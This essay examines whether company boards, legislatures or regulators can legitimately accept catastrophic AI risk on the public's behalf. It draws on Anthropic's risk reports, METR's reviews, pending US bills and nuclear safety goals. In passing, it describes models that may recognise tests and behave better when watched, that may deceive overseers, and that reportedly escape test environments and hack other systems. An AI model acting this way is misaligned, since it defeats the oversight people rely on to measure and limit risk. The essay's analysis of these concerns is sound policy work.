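OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what chance of such harm would be acceptable. Suppose a model could cause an accident that killed 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 50 if the chance is one in 100, and 0.005 if it is one in a million. Both chances are compatible with OpenAI's definition, so anyone who approved its framework would not know which they had approved. Google DeepMind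 excluded misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from its explicit criteria for accepting risk. It said its thresholds for that danger were still exploratory.

The companies also scored close to zero for seeking outside guidance or public input when deciding how much risk to tolerate. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the option to judge their safeguards by what competitors were doing. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer had already created the same danger without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would be small, though several such contributions could add up.

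Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation has limits. They judged documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. Their standard was deliberately ambitious for a young industry, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. But documents are the right thing to examine for authorization, because people cannot consent to a limit that a company has not disclosed.

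The scores do not cover the third version of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complained that it drops Anthropic's promises to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued more broadly that Anthropic can pull the industry towards better practices only if it stays at the frontier. The change may be good strategy, but it makes the policy a weaker basis for consent. If the public had accepted the earlier version because of its promise to stop, Anthropic could not assume that the public also accepted the new one.

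Companies sometimes restrain themselves. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests showed significant progress in hacking and autonomous programming. OpenAI ran those tests itself and had set the threshold that the model crossed.

### METR's review of a "low" risk

Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risk from its models. The second, from August 2026, covers February to July and is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a computer security blogger, notes that the second report raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

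Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with a chain of eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let them do harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all of their behaviour and that Anthropic's tests missed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The company also conceded that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

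METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so in effect they accepted something like the first claim and had more doubts about the rest.

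The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their reassurance will not last long, because it depends on a limit that Anthropic is working to overcome. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who studied all 186 pages would therefore have come away with too favourable an impression.

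The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion at its request.

METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis, as the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined the danger that AI systems might automate AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed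 the company's early-warning threshold. METR had judged Anthropic's previous report on the subject less favourably. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Better access did not make the public much better informed. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its overall conclusions about the risk and list what it could not discuss. Such secrecy may be reasonable, and a small body can examine evidence on everyone else's behalf, but the public then has to trust that body. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, describes a deeper problem in *Evidence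 about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not yet make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

Even a perfectly reliable rating of "low" would not show that a risk is low enough to accept. Someone might reasonably call a one-in-a-thousand chance low, even when it means eight million expected deaths. An evaluator can help establish the probability, but whether it is acceptable depends on what people are willing to risk, and for what.

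### Judging a risk and accepting it

Companies could reform their boards to meet most of the five tests. Directors can examine secret evidence, so they can be better informed than any electorate, provided that executives tell them the truth. OpenAI's safety committee can already rule on individual releases, and it could adopt a numerical limit on the total risk from a series of them. Boards can withdraw an approval and dismiss the executives who misused it. Their freedom to refuse is less secure. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman but could not make his removal last. A board also cannot stop rival companies, so if it believes powerful AI is coming anyway, it may feel that refusing would achieve nothing.

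The first test, which requires an authorizer to represent the risk-bearers, would be the hardest to meet through reform. OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees have a duty to consider the risk-bearers, who did not choose them and cannot replace them. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement and the trustees' reasons for important decisions, and could let organizations from many countries nominate trustees. By Montanaro's standard, those changes would make the trustees better representatives, although most of the world would still never have heard of them.

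The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that expertise does not by itself give someone the authority to decide for others. He calls the inference from one to the other the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A defender of the present arrangements might make this inference by arguing that trustees should decide because they understand the danger better than the public does. If an engineer in the back seat of the taxi in Häggström's example of the opening bridge knew the exact odds of clearing the gap, the other passengers should listen to her, but she could not accept those odds for them.

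In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if its directions help people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. A pharmacist has this kind of authority over how many pills I should take. On Raz's account, a wise enough board might have authority over AI risk without anyone's consent. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and whether to stake one's life on another person's project is plausibly one of them. The board would also have to show that its judgement was better than everyone else's, and METR's reviews are a reason to doubt that Anthropic can yet show this.

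Trustees need much less authority to refuse a risk than to accept one. If Anthropic's directors decided not to release a model because they thought it might kill people, they would not need permission from the people they had spared. Aaronson would point out that refusal has victims too, such as patients who die waiting for a cure the model might have found. Those patients have a reason to want the model, but a company does not usually wrong people by declining to sell them something that endangers everybody else. An unelected trustee with good evidence and no shares may therefore be well placed to refuse a risk, but could accept one only on the company's behalf.

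## National legislatures

A country's adult citizens elect the members of its national legislature and can replace them, a power they don't have over the trustees of an AI company. The legislature can also bind every company in the country at once. In Thompson's account, citizens give most of their consent through representatives, so a legislature is the body most likely to authorize a catastrophic risk. It could pass a statute that permits a defined risk, delegate the decision to an agency, or do nothing and let the companies go ahead.

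### Statutes and delegation

Congress came close to permitting a defined catastrophic risk in 1957. Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations while a single accident could bankrupt them, so the Price-Anderson Act limited their liability. Members had an Atomic Energy Commission estimate that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. Experts put the chance of a major accident at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion a year for each reactor. The Act capped compensation at $560 million, or eight percent of the worst-case property damage.

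Thompson could approve of much of this. Members knew roughly what they were accepting, could have refused, and answered to voters who might live near a reactor. The evidence was the weak point, because the Commission that supplied it also had the job of promoting nuclear power.

Legislatures usually leave the regulation of technical dangers to an agency, and the agency's approval then carries the citizens' consent only if the legislature has made enough of the decision itself. In a 1978 case about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had to make the basic decision for or against nuclear energy but could leave detailed safety standards to the executive. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim power over a question of great economic and political significance.

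A law that only told an agency to keep AI safe would be weak authority for allowing a one percent risk of extinction, since no elected member would have voted to allow such a risk. If Congress set the limit on risk and the agency worked out which models met it, citizens' consent could extend to the agency's decisions.

Congress has passed no law of either kind for catastrophic AI risk, so anyone who thinks it has authorized the companies must infer that from its silence.

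### Can silence be consent?

Silence can sometimes count as consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons thinks the members have all consented, because they know that the chairman is asking for their consent, have a reasonable time to object, know when that time ends, can object easily, and will not suffer badly if they do.

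The best case for reading Congress's silence in the same way is that its members know about the danger and could act. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". The Senate can also move quickly on AI, as it did in July 2025 when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. American courts sometimes treat long inaction as acquiescence. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a president's settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had known of similar settlements for decades and had not objected. Aaronson might add that requiring a vote on every new technology would have delayed useful ones such as the printing press.

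But legislators can be silent for many reasons. In a 1987 dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that Congress may leave a rule alone because members approve of it, but also because they cannot agree on a change, do not know about the rule, do not care, or are afraid to act.

There is good evidence that Congress is deadlocked over AI. Senators who objected loudly could not get a vote on their proposals. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill. John Kennedy had a "kill switch" bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in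 *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals.

The companies also lobby. Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal bill to lawmakers in the autumn of 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Dobel's doubts about leaders who shape the consent they receive apply to companies too, although there is nothing improper about a company offering lawmakers a draft.

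Some members may not know enough. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, has heard warnings of an existential threat for years, but was "not sure everyone in Congress" had been listening to experts as he had (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). In a September letter, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups were campaigning for regulation, so they had a reason to put the point strongly. They were probably right about the details of unreleased models, given how much evidence Anthropic withheld from the public versions of its risk reports.

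Congress's silence therefore fails most of Simmons's conditions. Nobody has given Congress a definite risk to consider and a deadline for objecting. Objecting is also difficult because a bill must pass both houses and then avoid or override a presidential veto. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage. A majority of members could therefore object to the risk and still fail to change the law.

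A legislature can agree in advance that its silence will count as approval. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of a large arms sale, usually 30 days ahead, and the sale may then proceed unless Congress passes a resolution against it. Members know which sale they are considering and how long they have to object. Blocking a sale is still hard because the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 after both houses voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress has no comparable procedure for AI models.

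Companies may be breaking no law when they release a model, but that does not mean the legislature has authorized the risk. It is also legal to lie to a friend about where you were last night, and nobody thinks Congress has taken part in the lie. Since Thompson counts omissions as causes, legislators who understood the danger and could have acted may share the blame for a catastrophe, but their negligence would not give the company permission.

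### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI (the most capable models), none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

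The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They had developed it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state laws (FPF, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding the states would make it do more harm than good. The draft would also have come closer to permission than congressional silence does, because Congress would have set no limit of its own while taking away state legislatures'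 power to refuse a risk.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. The bill relies on independent verification organizations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text, in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition covers everything from 51 serious injuries to human extinction and sets no maximum acceptable probability.

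Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would again do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put into law the Trump administration's present practice, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

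The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them internally or to customers. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The outline of 19 November also included incident reports and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

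SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, SAFE therefore comes closest to a decision about the total risk, not only the risk from one product. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, about as long as the extra time Amodei wanted for safety work.

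### Disclosure in the states, duties in Europe

State legislatures have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. California's SB 53 came first, and Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how the state applies it will matter for AI governance around the world.

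Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an oversight office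 in New York's Department of Financial Services.

The legislatures of California and New York both voted to forbid some catastrophic AI risks, then settled for disclosure requirements because their governors would sign them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it. This history is evidence against reading the disclosure laws as permission for companies to proceed. That reading is still stronger than the argument from silence, because legislators discussed catastrophic risk, defined it, and required companies to disclose it instead of banning it.

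Disclosure also has a different purpose from permission. Since 1986, federal law has required American factories to report the toxic chemicals they release. These reports help neighbours decide whether to object, but filing one does not mean that the neighbours have agreed to breathe the chemicals. SB 53 can help Californians in the same way, provided that somebody later gives them a way to refuse.

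The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, requires more than disclosure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to three percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

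So a public body in Europe can stop a dangerous model, but companies don't need its approval before they release a model. The Act also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice, signed by most leading Western developers, lets each company define its own criteria for acceptable risk and hold itself to them. The members who voted for the Act therefore authorized a way of managing risk, but they can hardly be said to have authorized any particular chance of catastrophe.

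### If the MONITOR Act were law

Without a licensing law, a company can release a new model even if Congress fails to agree on anything. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act in 2027, the company would have to apply for a license and wait until someone approved it, so deadlock would block the release.

The approval would also come from a body that represents many of the people at risk. Commerce Department officials are unelected, but a law passed by the representatives of about 340 million people would give them a mandate that OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees lack.

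The regulator would depend on the verification organizations for good information. If companies could choose and pay their own verifiers, they might look for lenient ones, as banks that sold mortgage bonds looked for lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A good law would let the regulator assign the verifier and see everything the verifier saw. The public would still have to take some of the evidence on trust.

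A licence for a named model is much more specific than the result of an election. But it would authorize a defined risk only if Congress had limited the risk a licence could cover, and a limit for each model would not be enough. If the regulator licensed 12 models a year, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance over five years would be nearly six percent. Members of Congress who had voted only for the limit on each model could fairly say that they had not agreed to that total.

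The regulator would be legally free to refuse, and its refusal would also bind the company's American rivals, which a company's board cannot do. But it would still face heavy pressure to approve, because a refusal might cost investors billions of dollars, and a president worried about China could appoint officials who would rarely refuse.

Accountability would be better than under any present arrangement, but slower than it looks. Congress could question the officials or repeal the law, and voters could replace the whole House within two years. But Congress could not cancel a single licence by a simple vote. The Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so members would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. Even if a regulator withdrew a licence, it could not recover a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

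A requirement for approval before release also comes late, because a company may use a new model for months to write code and do research before selling it. A model that escapes from the company's servers can hurt people whether or not it was ever for sale. Jacobs complained that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The coalition letter to the Senate also said that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Yet a company that kept its most dangerous model to itself would not need the release licence that Hashim and colleagues describe, so that model would remain unauthorized by Congress. The SAFE AI Act would largely close this gap by requiring tests before internal deployment.

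### What voters have decided

The American midterm elections of November 2026 fell short of the well-informed vote on AI risk that Häggström had in mind. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, and cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

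But the voters were thinking mainly of the data centres that AI companies need. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, and that large majorities did not want one in their community. In an NBC poll before the election, only 3 percent called AI data centres the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Voters worried mainly about the price of electricity. A vote against a data centre because of electricity bills does not show what chance of extinction the voter would accept.

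Voters did decide some questions directly, in 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Most of the measures were for bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and the side opposed to data centres won all but two. Data centre regulation was not on most ballots, but the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also had hard-line positions on it in their platforms (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). These were real refusals, but a company that loses a local vote can build in another county, where its models will be no safer.

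The AI industry did not win a mandate either. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Polls address risk more directly. In late September the Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, but only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to do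 a good job on AI.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October survey in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A September survey of 1,502 registered voters suggests that this opposition may not be strong. Voters in both parties wanted the American public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide the future of AI, but they ranked AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The September poll was for a group launched by Alex Bores, a politician whose campaign for Congress the industry had opposed, and asking voters to choose between the public and billionaires tends to encourage the first answer.

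None of these polls asked people whether they would accept a given probability of catastrophe. They still count against any company's claim of implied public consent, because most respondents wanted AI to slow down. A poll can neither authorize nor block a release, so the decision goes back to Congress. The new majority takes over in January, but it lacks the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate on most bills and has too few members in either house to override a veto.

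### The outvoted and the voteless

Suppose Congress overcomes all this and votes openly, on good evidence, to accept a definite risk of extinction. If Americans split 60 to 40 in favour, about 136 million people would face that risk against their will or, in the case of young children, without being able to form a view.

Democracies sometimes make dissenters risk their lives. They have conscripted people who voted against the war, and they allow nuclear power stations near people who campaigned against them. The majority's case is stronger here in one respect than when it voted to torture a prisoner, because its members would die too if the bet went badly. But its members might not gain equally if it went well, and children could not vote on it at all.

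Two German judgements suggest where the limit of a legislature's authority might lie. In the Kalkar case, the Constitutional Court said that all citizens must bear the small uncertainties that remain after a government has excluded every danger that practical reason can exclude. In 2006 the same court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. Parliament had approved this dirty-hands decision in advance and in public, much as Thompson would wish. The court held that the state could not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in the rescue of others. It also dismissed as unrealistic the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board.

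An AI company does not aim to kill anyone, so the risk it creates is closer to that of the Kalkar reactor than to that of shooting down a hijacked airliner. But a danger that informed people put at one or ten percent is not the kind of residual uncertainty the court had in mind in 1978. A legislature could plausibly authorize a tiny risk for its own citizens by an ordinary majority. It would need at least a very large majority, renewed as the evidence changed, to authorize a risk of a few percent.

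No majority in Congress, however large, can speak for people outside the country. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, partly because men who were too young to vote were being sent to die in Vietnam. Supporters of the change argued that people whom a government sends into mortal danger should have a say in choosing that government. About 96 percent of the people whom an American AI catastrophe might kill live in other countries and cannot vote for Congress.

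## Regulators

Even if Congress voted to accept some risk from AI, its members could not examine every new model. They would need a regulator, as they already have for reactors, aircraft and drugs. A company with a licence could then say that it had the citizens' consent, because the citizens had elected the legislature, the legislature had empowered the agency, and the agency had approved the model. The claim would be true only if each of them had the authority it passed on.

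### How a licence carries consent

An agency can give a company only the authority that the legislature gave the agency, just as a tenant whose lease allows subletting can sublet only the rooms she rents. The legislature therefore has to give the agency a clear mandate. Citizens also need to know the agency's reasons, courts have to be able to check that it kept to its mandate, and somebody must have the power to revoke the licence.

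Nuclear power is the best-developed example. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let private companies run reactors under licence and required "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Opponents of one reactor later persuaded a lower court to demand a fuller inquiry into nuclear waste. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), partly because "Congress has made a choice to at least try nuclear energy". Congress has made no comparable choice about catastrophic AI risk.

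The Act also gives people the right to ask for a hearing if a licence may affect their interests. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a case, decided by three appeal board judges in 1973, in which a New England campaign group intervened against the Vermont Yankee reactor. Courts can also check the regulator. In 1987 a federal appeals court threw out a rule on safety improvements because the rule could have let the regulator consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required, which Congress had not allowed. That same year the regulator ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

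These powers do little if the agency does not use them. UCS complained that nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met fire-protection rules dating from 1981. If that is right, the agency let companies run a risk that its own rules prohibited, and citizens who relied on those rules had not agreed to that risk.

An agency can also have the wrong loyalties. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take over regulation. The NRC's five commissioners serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. These rules give them some protection from a president who wants quick approvals, but Donald Trump dismissed one commissioner in June 2025.

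### The nuclear safety goals

"Adequate protection" is a vague phrase, and for decades no official document specified how much risk a reactor could impose on people nearby. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the NRC's safety goals to the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC published a proposal in February 1982 and its final statement in August 1986.

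The final statement has two numerical goals. Both concern an average person living near a plant, and the NRC expresses both as a share of risks that people already face:

- The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

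In the 1980s about five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore allowed a yearly risk of death of roughly one in two million from accidents and one in 500,000 from cancer.

Travers writes that the goals were discussed "in many forums" before the NRC adopted them. The NRC held workshops, invited public comments and tried out a preliminary version for two years. The NRC's history of the goals includes proposals from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund, and from General Atomic, which designed reactors. Many in the industry wanted a limit of 1 percent. The commissioners kept the stricter figure, which suggests they did not simply take the industry's advice.

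Even in this fairly good example, unelected officials chose the 0.1 percent figure, and Congress never voted on it. The goals were not a regulation. They mainly guided the NRC's staff in deciding which improvements to demand, so a plant that missed them did not automatically lose its licence. The officials' choice of number is defensible because Congress had already decided to have nuclear power, the officials explained themselves in public, and the number was very small.

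If the accident goal applied to AI and human extinction were the only danger, everyone on Earth would count as a neighbour, so the yearly risk of extinction could be at most one in two million. At that limit, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 4,000 a year. Aaronson's two percent, spread over twenty years, comes to about 0.1 percent a year, which is 2,000 times the limit.

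A defender of AI could reply that its benefits may be far larger than those of another power station, which can justify a higher limit. But the goals limit the risk to each individual and do not count it as worse if everybody dies at once. Most people would probably want a stricter limit for extinction than for the same number of expected deaths in separate accidents.

### Risks chosen and risks imposed

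The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk people accept from their behavior. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the deaths per hour of exposure from various activities with their benefits. He separated the risks people choose, such as skiing, from those others impose on them, such as living near a power station. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk when they choose it.

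Starr's explanation was that someone who chooses a risk can weigh it by her own values and stop when she likes. When a government or company imposes a risk, it does the weighing, and the people exposed often cannot leave. By Starr's factor, a person who would choose to take a two percent chance of death might accept only a 0.002 percent chance imposed by someone else.

The exact factor deserves little trust. Starr inferred what people accept from what they put up with, but a family may live beside a chemical works because it cannot afford to move. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined his benefit-risk relationships and noted that researchers can also use surveys to find out what people want. When Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the respondents thought many existing risks were too high. They also cared about whether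 a danger was unfamiliar or could kill many people at once, which may explain some of the difference that Starr attributed to choice. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold.

These objections may discredit Starr's number, but they don't undermine his distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks. People have good reason to demand more safety from dangers they cannot refuse, and almost no one can refuse catastrophic AI risk. But even the best study of people's behaviour cannot replace asking them.

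### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy much of this by requiring a licence before a company runs a model, publishing its reasons, hearing objections and ordering shutdowns. The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. METR's staff have had similar access at Anthropic since October, but only because Anthropic allows it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

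The numerical risk estimates used for nuclear reactors are harder to produce for AI. Engineers estimate the risk from a reactor by breaking an accident into steps and multiplying their probabilities. If a pump fails once in 1,000 demands and an independent backup fails once in 100, both will fail about once in 100,000. Engineers can estimate these rates because pumps have long service records, but nobody has a comparable record of how often a new model will try to deceive its overseers. AI safeguards may not be independent either, because a model capable of defeating one may be capable of defeating the next.

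Testing cannot easily show that a system's failure rate is very low. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model must not behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested.

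The area a reactor accident would endanger is also roughly known. American plants have emergency plans for people within about ten miles, and the NRC can identify the people who live there and invite them to a hearing. A model that escaped onto the internet or helped someone start a pandemic could kill people anywhere, so there is no obvious group of people to consult.

Finally, reactors change more slowly than AI models. The NRC initially licenses a reactor for up to 40 years, and it had time to spend over four years turning its proposal into final goals. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and can change an existing one by giving it new tools or more training. A licence for a model would have to lapse after a significant change, and the limit on risk would have to be in place before anyone knew what the next model could do.

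### Who sets the limits now?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that the technologists who build AI have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They write mostly about military uses of AI. They say that the amount of risk a society will bear should determine the threshold at which somebody must act. No public body has settled how much risk from AI is acceptable, so companies and AI safety organizations have set their own thresholds.

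Khlaaf and Myers West rely on Starr, who thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring risk. In his view, a society that lets its experts decide which risks are acceptable is behaving like an autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West also use his distinction between individual and societal scales of harm. The individual scale treats a year's disability for one person as worse than a day's disability for each of 365 people, while the societal scale adds up the total. Starr thought that autocracies and armies rely too heavily on the societal scale, and that democracies use both.

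They are largely right about who decides. Stelling and colleagues found later in 2025 that the big AI companies wrote their safety frameworks with almost no public input. A company that uses such a framework to approve a model both measures the danger and accepts it for everyone else.

But their account of nuclear history is too flattering. They say that elected representatives, regulators and experts set American safety thresholds through broad democratic deliberation. Five appointed commissioners chose the figure for the safety goals after hearing from the industry and the public. Starr, who founded the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, 200 times the risk that the NRC's accident goal allowed. The public got a hearing, which is more than AI companies give it, but it did not make the decision.

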